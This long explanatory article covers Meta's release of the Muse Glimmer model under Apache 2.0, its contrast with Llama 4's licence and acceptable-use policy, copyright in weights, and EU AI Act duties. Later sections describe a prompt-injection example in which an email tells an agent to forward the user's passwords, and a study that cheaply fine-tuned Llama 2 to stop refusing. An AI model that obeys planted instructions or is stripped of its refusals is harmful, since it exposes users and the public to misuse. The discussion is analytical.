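- Users must comply with export controls and sanctions.

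Apache 2.0 lets NVIDIA sublicense the model and set its own terms for a modified version, but NVIDIA can't take away the rights Meta has granted. Under section 2, each recipient gets those rights directly from Meta, so a developer who dislikes NVIDIA's terms can download the original from Hugging Face and use it under Apache 2.0 instead.

For most customers, the limits of the trial service probably matter more than the agreement. An NVIDIA representative explains in the NVIDIA Developer Forums' *“Request More” (+4,000 credits) option on build.nvidia.com* that a trial has no time limit and covers prototyping, research, development and testing. Putting an application into production requires an NVIDIA AI Enterprise license. Apache 2.0 has no such restriction, so a company that runs the weights on its own computers can put them into production immediately.

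NVIDIA does the same with other companies' models. According to its *GLM-5.3 Flash* page, NVIDIA's agreement governs use of that Chinese model, whose own license is MIT.

### Whether copyright covers weights

Apart from its patent section, Apache 2.0 is a copyright license, so it depends on there being a copyright to license. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that a model's weights are probably not copyrightable under US law.

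One of Henderson and Lemley's reasons is that weights lack a human author. The US Copyright Office compares a person who writes a prompt for an AI system to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, and it generally refuses to register the result. Henderson and Lemley think that training a model, in which developers choose only the data and the method, is at least as far from authorship. Muse Glimmer may be a weaker candidate for copyright than most models, because for most of its initial training the target was another model's scores. Their other reason is that weights are functional, and copyright does not protect procedures or methods of operation.

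A serious counterargument is that a compiled program is also a long string of numbers that people cannot read, and a US appeals court held in 1983 that copying one is infringement. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiled program is a translation of text that programmers wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights.

They also doubt that weights qualify as a compilation of the training data. US law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged the material creatively, and they do not think taking everything available on the web is creative enough. AI companies would also be unwise to argue that their models contain the training data, because authors suing those companies make the same claim.

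In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation agrees that weights are data and contain no copyrightable work. He worries that people who receive them under a copyright license cannot tell whether they have all the rights they need. In May 2026 the foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive license developed with Meta and other companies. It covers database rights and trade secrets as well as copyright and patents. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, sees no compelling reason to choose it over Apache 2.0, which people already understand for both software and models.

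Fontana's view is more convincing as applied to Muse Glimmer's users. If copyright protects the weights, Apache 2.0 gives users permission, and if it does not, they don't need that permission. Meta could hardly claim a trade secret in files it has published. Database rights are a slightly better reason for concern, because the European Union, unlike the United States, has a separate right in databases, and Apache 2.0 does not mention it. But Meta would have to enforce that right by suing people for using a model it had invited them to use.

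The uncertainty over whether copyright protects model weights is a bigger problem for Meta than for its users. If it does not, people could leave out the license text and the notice of changes, and Meta would have no claim against them unless they had agreed to a contract. Meta would lose little in the case of Muse Glimmer, but Llama 4's user threshold, acceptable use policy and naming rule would depend on contract alone. Open-source licensing has relied mainly on copyright, and the lawyer McCoy Smith discussed whether copyright can keep AI open at all in the Open Source Initiative's webinar *Copyright*.

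Whether a contract exists depends on how people get the model. Henderson and Lemley describe a 2025 ruling in which a US appeals court sorted online terms into three groups. Courts enforce "clickwrap" terms, which users must click to accept, but not "browsewrap" terms, which are only posted on a site. Sign-in pages that mention the terms near a button fall between the two.

Meta's official Llama downloads require users to click to accept the license. Muse Glimmer has no acceptance form on Hugging Face, and the page gives a command that downloads the files directly. Meta therefore probably has no contract with most people who download the model, and would find it hard to hold them to anything beyond Apache 2.0, including the usage policy mentioned in the model card. Meta lost a similar argument in 2024, when a judge rejected its claim that the data company Bright Data had broken the terms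 of use of Facebook and Instagram. The judge's reason was that Bright Data had collected public information without logging in.

Even clickwrap would not guarantee that all of Llama's terms are enforceable. It does not bind people who get the model from a copy that someone else uploaded. Henderson and Lemley also expect courts to reject many terms that restrict competition or copying, even against someone who clicked to accept them, partly because federal copyright law can override contract claims under state law. They think courts are more likely to enforce some narrow rules on responsible use. When they wrote, no model maker had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms.

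### What "source" and "derivative work" mean for a model

Apache 2.0 defines the source form of a work as "the preferred form for making modifications" and the object form as anything produced by mechanically transforming the source. In software, the source is the text that programmers write and the object form is the compiled program.

The full-precision weights of Muse Glimmer could be either source or object form. Most people who modify a model start from such weights, and Meta describes these files as the ones for fine-tuning, so they look like source. The 4-bit versions would then be object form, because a program makes them from the full-precision files. But all the weights are object form to a developer who wants to remove certain documents from the model's training, because that requires the data and the training code. Fontana is content to use Apache 2.0 for weights, but also sees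 "strong arguments that training data is the AI analogue of source code".

Whether the weights count as source or object form hardly affects what users can do, because Apache 2.0 grants the same rights in both forms and does not require anyone to supply the source. The distinction mainly affects the duty to keep existing notices, which applies only to the source form of a derivative work. It would matter a great deal under a copyleft license such as the GNU General Public License, which does require people to supply the source.

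The definition of a derivative work also fits models poorly. The changes must amount to "an original work of authorship", and a fine-tuned model fails that test if no human is the author of its weights. This is mostly harmless, because section 4 also lets people distribute copies "with or without modifications" and set their own terms for the modifications. It is a bigger problem for a company that sells its fine-tuned model under closed terms. If nobody holds copyright in the weights, the company can stop its customers from copying them only by contract, as Meta would have to do with Llama.

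Developers often store the result of light fine-tuning as an adapter, a small separate file that a program combines with the original weights. Apache 2.0's definition of derivative works excludes works that "remain separable from" the original. A developer who distributes only an adapter for Muse Glimmer could therefore argue that none of the duties in section 4 apply. The Llama 4 naming rule would be harder to avoid, because it applies to anyone who uses Llama to fine-tune or improve a model and then releases that model.

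A distilled model is even further from the original, because it normally contains none of the original's weights. Henderson and Lemley note that a derivative work in copyright law has to be substantially similar to a particular original, and that a model is rarely similar enough to any of the works it was trained on. They also think that a model's maker does not own its outputs. On that reasoning, a laboratory that trains a new model on Muse Glimmer's answers can release it without the Apache license or any credit. But if developers cut layers out of Muse Glimmer and then use distillation to restore the lost quality, the resulting model still contains some of Meta's weights, so they would have to include the license.

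## What is lost and gained when the ban on harmful uses goes

Using Muse Glimmer to write a computer virus is illegal in most countries but does not break the license, because Apache 2.0 does not restrict what the model is used for. Doing the same with Llama 4 would also break Meta's terms, and Meta could then end the person's right to use the model.

### What Meta's policy forbade

Each Llama license had a clause that made the acceptable use policy binding. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for instance, requires users to adhere to the policy and incorporates it "by reference", which gives the list of forbidden uses the same force as the license itself. In the policy for Llama 4, Meta sorts most of the forbidden uses into three groups:

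- Breaking the law or violating other people's rights. This group includes terrorism, child exploitation, harassment, discrimination in jobs, credit or housing, practicing law or medicine without a license, misuse of personal data, and malware.
- Activities that risk death or injury. Meta's examples include military work, espionage, the nuclear industry, guns, controlled substances, critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, heavy machinery and self-harm.
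- Deception, such as fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, fake reviews, and passing off the model's output as written by a human.

Users also had to disclose any known dangers of their AI systems. They agreed not to "allow others" to use the model in forbidden ways, so a company that hosted Llama had some responsibility for how its customers used it.

Most of these bans were already in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*. By Llama 4, Meta had added references to US laws on biological and chemical weapons and had banned users from removing safety measures or enabling "functionality disabled by Meta".

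Much of the policy bans acts that are already crimes, and one item is "any other criminal activity", so dropping the policy matters most for uses that are otherwise legal.

| Use | Llama 4 policy | What still applies with Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware to break into a bank | Forbidden | Criminal law |
| Posting fake product reviews | Forbidden | Consumer protection law in many countries |
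| Managing a city's electric grid | Forbidden | Regulation of utilities |
| Analyzing intelligence for an army | Forbidden unless Meta agrees | The army's own rules, and laws on arms and sanctions |
| Sending a letter the model wrote and claiming a person wrote it | Forbidden | Usually nothing |
| Removing the model's safety training | Forbidden | Usually nothing |

### The case for binding terms

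A behavioral-use license forbids certain uses but is otherwise generous. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) explains the reasoning behind them. Developers want to share their work, but they often know better than anyone how it could hurt people. An ordinary open-source license gives them no say in how others use it, so some would rather not release it. A behavioral-use license lets them share the work while restricting how others use it. The BigScience project, an international group of researchers, released its language model BLOOM under such a license in 2022. Among other things, the license forbids using the model for law enforcement or to interpret medical results.

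RAIL licenses require anyone who passes on a copy or a fine-tuned version of the model to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. Copyleft licenses use the same mechanism to keep software free.

Supporters of the ban expect it to influence people who work for organizations with something to lose, a much larger group than the determined criminals they expect to ignore it. An engineer asked to build a system for screening asylum seekers can point to a written term and say the company has no right to use the model that way, which is stronger than a personal objection. A legal department will stop a project that breaches a license even if it would never debate the project's ethics. If many developers adopt similar terms, the terms also start to define what the field considers acceptable.

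A license can also cover harms that the law does not yet prohibit. People made sexual deepfakes of real women for years before most legislatures acted, while a developer can add a ban to a license in an afternoon. If someone breaches the ban, the developer can end the license, demand that the user delete the model, and sue if necessary. The ban also gives hosting platforms a clear reason to take down a copy.

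In a 2016 precedent from biology, the Broad Institute licensed its CRISPR gene-editing patents to Monsanto for use in agriculture but ruled out gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), sterile seeds and some work on tobacco. Those limits were much easier to police than a model license, because the institute had one licensee, which had signed a contract and had a strong interest in staying on good terms. Llama had an enormous number of users, many of whom Meta could not have identified.

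### The case against them

Defenders of open-source principles object first to the vagueness of the terms. Meta's ban on the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery" could cover a program that controls trains, but also one that answers a bus driver's questions about the timetable. Meta tries to clear up some of this in its FAQ. An electric company could not use Llama to manage Burlington's power grid, but could use it for work unrelated to running the grid. The FAQ's definition of critical infrastructure still leaves much unclear, because it includes bridges, tunnels, utilities and "related facilities and services, etc."

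Its definition of disinformation is broader still, covering false or inaccurate information that "is intended to (or does) mislead". Under that wording, a small newspaper that unknowingly misleads readers by publishing an error from Llama has generated disinformation and breached its license.

The second objection concerns enforcement. Meta cannot see how people use a downloaded model, so it depends on others to report misuse to an email address given in the policy. Only Meta can enforce the license. A woman whose former partner uses Llama to harass her can go to the police or sue him, but she cannot ask a court to enforce the license because she is not a party to it.

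Little is known about how companies enforce such policies. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) looked at ten leading developers and found that all published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The ten include companies that run their models on their own servers, where enforcement is far easier than for downloaded weights.

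If enforcement is rare, a ban on harmful uses mainly restricts the people who obey it. A fraudster ignores the policy, while a water company's lawyers read it and tell the engineers to find another model. Richard Stallman, founder of the Free Software Foundation, made a related point in *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them* (2012). He argued that a license forbidding torture would not work, because developers need the state to enforce a license, and a state that wants to torture people will ignore the license.

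Restrictions also accumulate when software is combined. A typical product contains hundreds of components, and open-source licenses let a company combine them without checking whether each author approves of its business. If a tenth of those authors added their own lists of forbidden uses, the company would have to compare all the lists every time the product changed. "On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI," a 2024 paper, counts about 40,000 repositories that had adopted responsible AI licenses (RAIL) by the end of 2023 and argues for standard clauses and tools for choosing among them. Standard clauses would reduce the work of comparing licenses, but a private developer would still decide which lawful activities to exclude.

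### A Chinese military chatbot and an American exception

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions to support operational decisions. Reuters reported on the paper on 1 November 2024 but could not confirm what ChatBIT could do.

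Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorized and violated its acceptable use policy. It also called the role of a single outdated model irrelevant compared with China's own spending on AI. Meta is not known to have taken legal action. A California court could have ruled against the researchers, but it had no practical way to make a military academy in Beijing delete its copy of the model. In early 2025, ATL FM News cited a US adversary's apparent use of Llama for a defense chatbot as a drawback of Meta's open releases.

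Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defense and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It later extended the offer to allied countries. Meta granted these permissions without rewriting the ban. The Llama 4 policy, published five months after the announcement, still forbids "military, warfare" uses and espionage, and mentions no exception.

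Critics of use restrictions can cite most of this as evidence. The ban did not stop the one army Meta wanted to keep out, and the researchers were unconcerned enough to name Llama in a published paper. An American contractor, which would have obeyed the ban, needed Meta's permission. The exception also makes it hard to describe the clause as a judgment that military use is harmful, because in practice the clause let Meta choose which armies were allowed to use the model. Meta may have chosen well, but the Open Source Definition rules out this kind of discrimination between users.

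Supporters of the ban can answer that a hostile army is the hardest case, and that nobody proposed licenses as a defense against one. The policy did let Meta say immediately that the use was forbidden. If the researchers had built ChatBIT on Muse Glimmer, Meta could have said only that it disapproved. That difference matters to a company facing questions from Congress, but matters little to everyone else. The power to grant exceptions also has some value, because it let Meta start with a broad ban and relax it for users it trusted.

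The episode provides little evidence about the supporters' main claim, that binding terms influence ordinary companies. Nobody knows how often a firm read the policy and dropped a project, because such decisions leave no trace. It probably did happen, since large companies check licenses. But the projects most likely to be dropped were lawful ones in restricted fields, such as software for a power station, because a law-abiding company would not have been planning fraud or terrorism. For downloadable weights, removing the ban therefore seems to give up little protection against serious misuse. The clearest losses are a legal ground for action against identifiable companies in countries where a court order would work, and a rule against removing the model's safeguards.

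### What Muse Glimmer has instead

Meta now relies on the model's own behavior and on the developers who build products with it. *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes training the model first on curated examples of good behavior, including refusals of harmful requests, and then with reinforcement learning that penalized violations of Meta's safety policies and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests. To produce examples of agents at work, Meta had Muse Spark carry out simulated tasks and discarded the attempts in which the agent obeyed a malicious instruction, refused something harmless or failed to finish the task.

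A large part of this training protects the user from other people. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an email might contain hidden instructions telling the agent that reads it to forward the user's passwords. In Meta's tests, these attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against Muse Glimmer, compared with 25.6% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. On a test of whether models disclose personal information where it doesn't belong, Muse Glimmer had a violation rate of 26.4%, compared with 12.1% for Gemma and 53.4% for Qwen. These tests don't measure whether the model would help a criminal, and the model card has no figure for how often Muse Glimmer refuses harmful requests.

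Anyone who has the weights can undo safety training. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model until it almost never refused a harmful request, using one graphics card and less than $200. The Llama 4 policy bans this, at least on paper, because it prohibits circumventing safety measures. Apache 2.0 has no such ban, so people can remove the refusals from Muse Glimmer and publish the result under the same license, provided they include the license and the required notices. Some will have good reasons to do this. Security researchers often need a model that will discuss how an attack works, and others want to study how refusal training fails.

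In the card, Meta also "strongly" advises against deploying Muse Glimmer without guardrails, which are controls that a developer builds around a model. It suggests asking a human to confirm any irreversible action, and tells developers to run safety tests for their own applications and languages. NVIDIA gives similar advice to users of its hosted version. Apache 2.0 does not require anyone to follow this advice. Meta's own safety tests for common uses such as chatbots included filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who runs the bare weights on a laptop has no such filters unless they add them, so these tests may make the model look safer than it is in that setting.

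### The "moderate or lower" rating

Meta separately assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over an AI system. For each area, Meta identifies scenarios that could lead to a catastrophic outcome and considers how much the model would help someone carry them out. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate the risk as critical, high, or "moderate or lower", typically after tests on a version of the model without safety mitigations. Such tests matter for open-weight models because users can remove the mitigations themselves.

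The framework applies only to what Meta calls frontier AI. Meta says in the model card that Muse Glimmer is not frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, but that it assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence". It gave Muse Glimmer the lowest of the three ratings in all three areas. For cyberattacks and loss of control, Meta inferred the rating because Muse Spark 1.0, a stronger model, had received the same one. Meta's announcement, as reprinted by IT-Online, makes the assessment sound more thorough. It says that Meta evaluated Muse Glimmer under the framework's standards and assessed it for open-weight release "across all relevant categories", but does not mention that two of the three ratings were inferred.

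For chemistry and biology, Meta did test the model. The card gives these scores, with the much larger open-weight model Kimi K3 for comparison:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Muse Glimmer | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 89.1% | 86.5% | 84.8% | 85.9% |
| ProtocolQA | 81.9% | 80.2% | 69.1% | 75.8% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 84.2% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 80.5% |
| HPCT | 59.6% | 52.3% | 48.7% | 54.0% |
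| VCT | 48.0% | 37.0% | 33.7% | 43.5% |
| MBCT | 58.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% | 50.6% |

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make weapons. ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers solving practical problems in virus research. Muse Glimmer came first among the three models of its size on two of the six tests, second on three and last on one. It scored below Kimi K3 on all six, though by less than two points on ProtocolQA. Meta concludes that the release is "unlikely to materially enable new threats". It adds that further tests, on the obstacles a real attacker would face, led to the same rating.

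Meta uses the benchmarks to argue that Muse Glimmer adds little marginal risk, because a person who wants help with a pathogen can already download Kimi K3 and get better answers. The scores support that argument, but they do not show that Muse Glimmer knows little about dangerous biology. When Götting and colleagues introduced the VCT in 2025, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialties. Muse Glimmer's 37% is well above that if Meta scored the test in the same way. Growing a virus also takes equipment, materials and practice, so the tests on real-world obstacles matter more. Meta gives only the overall result of those tests in the card and refers readers to its report on Muse Spark for the methods.

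Each release also makes it easier to argue that the next one adds little risk. The next developer can now point to Muse Glimmer for comparison, and a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single step looking significant. Meta's framework partly guards against this because its thresholds depend on how much a model would contribute to a threat scenario, not only on how it compares with other models.

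### The missing usage policy

In mid-August 2026, Meta's model card contained the sentence "Our Usage Policy can be found here", followed by the word "link" in brackets where the address should have been. The Hugging Face page for *Optime 30B*, a renamed copy of the model, had the same gap. Six weeks after the release, the list of terms and policies on Meta's developer site contained terms of service, a privacy policy and a cookie policy, but no usage policy for Muse Glimmer. In the main text of its October report, the Muse Glimmer team discusses safety at length but does not mention a usage policy.

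There is no public sign that a usage policy for Muse Glimmer exists, though some hosting companies write as if it does. Baseten says that Apache 2.0 allows commercial use of the model "subject to its terms and usage policy", but does not show the policy. Vercel tells users on its *Muse Glimmer 30B* page that Meta's terms and privacy policies apply, but does not mention a list of forbidden uses.

The sentence may be left over from a draft. Under Meta's Llama 4 card, a use was out of scope if it broke the law or if the acceptable use policy and the Llama 4 license prohibited it. The Muse Glimmer card has nearly the same wording, but with the Apache license in place of both documents. Whoever edited that line seems to have understood that the policy no longer applied, but may have missed the reference further down. Or Meta may have planned a voluntary policy and never published it.

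Even if Meta published a policy, it would not bind people who download the weights, because Apache 2.0 does not incorporate an outside policy as the Llama licenses do. The sentence in the card appears in advice to developers, not in terms that anyone has to accept. A longer study of such policies, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), notes that lists of out-of-scope uses in model cards are not legally binding. The same applies to the card's statement that Meta does not intend people under 18 to download or use the model.

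The model card's list of out-of-scope uses adds almost no restrictions. It excludes illegal uses, which the law already forbids, and any use "prohibited by the Apache 2.0 License terms", but those terms don't prohibit any uses.

A company that hosts Muse Glimmer online can still forbid certain uses in its own contract and cut off customers who break the rules. Those customers could then download the model and run it themselves.

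## The case that Muse Glimmer is open source

On the day of the release, Meta said in its announcement, most of which Davison reprinted, that it was "open sourcing the model weights". Hugging Face described the whole model as open source in the title of its post and called Meta one of the "OGs of open source LLMs". Neither company defended the label at length. The argument for it starts from the license, but anyone making it also has to explain how a model can be open source when its training data is secret.

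### The argument from the license

People judge whether software is open source by its code and its license, not by how the programmers wrote it or which books they learned from. The Open Source Initiative approved Apache 2.0 long ago. The Initiative's two objections to the Llama licenses, that they exclude certain companies and certain uses, do not apply to Muse Glimmer. On this view, Meta has removed the restrictions that made it wrong to call Llama open source.

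The best reply is that the OSI approves a license's terms, not whatever a company releases under them. The Open Source Definition also requires source code, so a program released under Apache 2.0 only in compiled form would not be open source. *Llama 4*, an entry in the OSAI Index, a catalog that rates models for openness, applies a similar standard, giving full marks on licensing only if OSI-approved licenses cover the entire project, including the data sources and the training code.

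Supporters can also point out that anyone may run the model, change it and sell it without asking permission. Developers used that freedom immediately. Unsloth, another company, made a converted version, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, from the weights alone. Willison spent the day of the release using an 18.16 GB version from LM Studio, a program for running models at home, and connected it to a home-made coding agent. Under the Llama 4 license, anyone distributing such a version would have had to include Meta's agreement and display "Built with Llama". Willison praised the "clean" license, which supports this practical point, but called the release "open weights", so the praise doesn't support the label "open source".

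Critics reply that open source also means being able to study a program. Users of Muse Glimmer can inspect its weights, but they can't trace a wrong or biased answer back to the training documents that caused it.

### Weights as the form that developers modify

Apache 2.0 defines source as the preferred form for making modifications, and supporters say that for a language model this means the weights. A programmer needs the source code to change a compiled program, because editing machine code by hand is impractical. But a developer who wants to change Muse Glimmer starts with the weights and trains them further, and would probably do so even with all of Meta's training data.

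Meta's own team trained the model in three phases. In the later two, it took the weights it already had and trained them further, using longer documents, more examples of agents at work, and reinforcement learning.

Hugging Face estimated how much hardware different kinds of further training require, in Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each:

| Kind of training | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning on worked examples | One |
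| Full fine-tuning on worked examples | Eight |
| Light fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | One, though it is slow, or eight, with four generating answers and four training |
| Full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | Usually more than eight |

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards the better attempts. A developer has to supply examples or tasks for these methods but doesn't need anything from Meta's collection. Hugging Face fine-tuned the model on images so that it would answer in a fixed structure, and experimented with reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

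Most of these developers could do little with the original data anyway. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a common rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text. Muse Glimmer has 29.6 billion parameters, so training it on 10 trillion tokens, for example, would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Eight H100 chips would need roughly 14 years at half their peak speed, the rate used in the guidelines' examples.

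Some changes do require the training data, however. A developer who wants to remove someone's private details from Muse Glimmer can train it not to repeat them, but can't retrain it with those details removed from the data. Meta also released only the finished weights, so nobody outside the company can start from a copy that predates the safety training. The weights are therefore the preferred form for most of the changes developers make, rather than for nearly all of them, as a program's source code is.

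### Training data that nobody may republish

Another argument is that if the definition of open source required developers to release their training data, only models trained on public-domain and freely licensed text could qualify, which would exclude most of the useful ones. EU copyright law, for instance, allows developers to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right, but it does not allow them to post the collection online. A developer could therefore train lawfully on a newspaper's archive and give the model away with no conditions, but still have no lawful way to make it open source under that definition.

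Meta could hardly publish all of Muse Glimmer's training data without breaking contracts and exposing its users. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which EU law requires, lists the sources for Muse Spark. They include datasets licensed from rights holders, private datasets from other companies, posts from Facebook and Instagram, and people's conversations with the model itself. Meta has said that it trained Muse Glimmer on a similar mix.

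This is a good reason for Meta to keep the text private, but it doesn't explain why the result should be called open source. A program with secret code is closed, even if the company has equally good reasons for keeping it secret. The argument also doesn't apply to the training code or a detailed list of sources, which Meta could publish without reproducing anyone's work. For data that a developer can't share, the OSI's Open Source AI Definition requires only information about the data, so the argument matters only under a stricter definition that requires the data itself.

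### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The strict demand for data has also failed to make its way into European law. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies that put such models on the EU market under their own names. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text of the main provision, lists four of these duties:

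- Keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

The first two obligations do not apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage. Article 54 of the Act also exempts providers of these models from the requirement that providers outside the EU appoint a representative there. Neither exemption requires the provider to publish the training data.

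Supporters of the open-source label can also cite the Act's preamble, which says that models released on these terms should be considered to ensure "high levels of transparency and openness". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines calls them simply "open-source models".

The Act is weaker support than it looks, because lawmakers were deciding who must provide documentation, not defining "open source". Article 53 refers to models released under an open-source license, and everyone agrees that Muse Glimmer has such a license. According to the guidelines, these models still need a copyright policy and a data summary because an open-source license does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. People who deny that Muse Glimmer is open source make much the same point.

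### Which license terms disqualify a model

The European Commission published its guidelines in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission uses them as the basis for enforcement. Under the guidelines, a license must give everyone the rights to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. If any of these rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption.

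The guidelines give four examples of terms that disqualify a license:

- Limits to noncommercial or research use.
- Bans on distributing the model or parts of it.
- Restrictions that depend on the number of users, such as a requirement for an extra license above a certain number of monthly active users.
- Requirements to get a separate commercial license for particular uses.

Under the EU's exemption, a license may require people to credit the original developer and to pass the model on under the same or similar terms. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups of users. The Open Source Definition allows no restrictions on use, so a license with a short, careful list of forbidden uses could qualify for the exemption and still fail the OSI's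 test.

The exemption also depends on the provider not making money from access to the model. Under the guidelines, a provider fails this condition if it gives academics a free license but charges businesses, or if it charges for use above a certain scale. It also fails if it requires users to hand over personal data, unless it uses the data strictly for security. It can still sell optional services alongside a free model.

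### Llama 4 under these rules

Although the user threshold in Meta's license affects only a handful of companies, it is enough to disqualify Llama 4 because the guidelines use almost exactly this case as an example.

The European exclusion in Meta's policy is a second, independent failure to meet the guidelines, which define access as a right for "anyone interested" and allow identity checks only if they don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. It would be odd for a model to qualify for an exemption meant to help the European economy if European companies had no right to build on it.

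Other Llama terms are harder to judge. Meta asks for a full legal name and date of birth before download, which might pass as a security measure, but Meta would have to show that it used the information only for that purpose. The requirement to display "Built with Llama" looks like ordinary credit. The rule that a model trained on Llama's outputs must have a name starting with "Llama" goes further, because that model may contain none of Llama's weights. In the acceptable use policy, the ban on helping people make biological weapons would probably count as a proportionate safety term. The policy also bans passing off the model's writing as a person's, and it is hard to see what risk to public safety justifies that.

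Meta would probably count as Llama 4's provider under the Act and owe all the duties, although it might argue that they don't apply because it never offered the model to Europeans. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer outside the EU can become the provider when another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, unless the developer has explicitly excluded use there. Meta has not done so. Its FAQ tells companies based outside the EU that they may sell products containing the multimodal Llama models to European customers. For models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

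### Muse Glimmer under these rules

Muse Glimmer passes the license test. Apache 2.0 grants all four rights to everyone, including Europeans, and the guidelines allow its notice requirements as a form of credit. Meta provides the weights for free and doesn't require users to fill in a form.

The required information is public too. The guidelines require, at a minimum, information about the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the compressed files, covers all of these, including the number of layers and the settings for running the model. The card's broken reference to a usage policy should not weaken the case, since the guidelines do not list such a policy among the required items.

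The remaining condition is that the model must not pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta gives no figure in the card, but by the rule of thumb, Muse Glimmer would reach that threshold at about 56 trillion training tokens. The longest training run among the European Commission's worked examples used 36 trillion tokens. Training a model of Muse Glimmer's size on that many tokens would take about 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about two-thirds of the threshold.

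This estimate leaves out Muse Spark's computation. Under the guidelines, providers need not count the computation used to train a parent model for distillation. This matters for Muse Glimmer because training a model as large as Muse Spark could easily take the total past the limit. The exclusion does not cover private synthetic data, so Meta would have to count the computation Muse Spark used to write examples of agent tasks, including the attempts that the team threw away.

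Muse Glimmer is therefore probably below the limit, though outsiders can't confirm it. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if it matches the most advanced ones, but Muse Glimmer is well short of that.

### The duties that remain

| Duty | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No |
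| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Yes | Yes |
| When the duties apply | By 2 August 2027 | From release |

The exemption spares Meta less work than the table suggests. Meta's summary for Muse Spark lists an Irish subsidiary as the provider, and if the same is true of Muse Glimmer, Meta would not need a representative even without the exemption. The model card already contains much of the information for companies that build on the model. The exemption mainly spares Meta from preparing the file for the authorities, which would have to include details such as the computing resources and energy used for training.

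Developers who fine-tune Muse Glimmer rarely take on duties of their own. The European Commission says in its FAQ that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Meta does not give the original computation in the model card. However, the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at 10²³ operations, and even a third of that would take eight H100 chips more than three months. The threshold for Muse Glimmer is almost certainly much higher.

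Meta's copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect the choices of owners who have reserved their rights against data mining. The EU's code of practice offers a standard way to show compliance, but Meta states in the Muse Spark summary that it has not signed the code. It therefore has to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Since 2 August 2026, eight days before Muse Glimmer came out, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

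Meta has published a summary of Muse Glimmer's training content. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin grade such summaries from A+ to F, using the method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Their running list of results, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives Muse Glimmer's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. These are the researchers' own grades, and a low grade does not mean that Meta has broken the law.

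Muse Spark's summary received the same two grades, which makes sense given what it leaves out. The EU's template asks for a list of large public datasets, but Meta names none and writes that it used a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products. The template also asks for the most important websites that Meta's crawlers visited, but Meta refers readers to its developer site for information about the crawlers.

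The summary can also be hard to find. A second *General FAQ* from the European Commission, about these summaries, says that providers should make them available wherever they distribute the model. Meta's Hugging Face card for the compressed files does not mention a summary.

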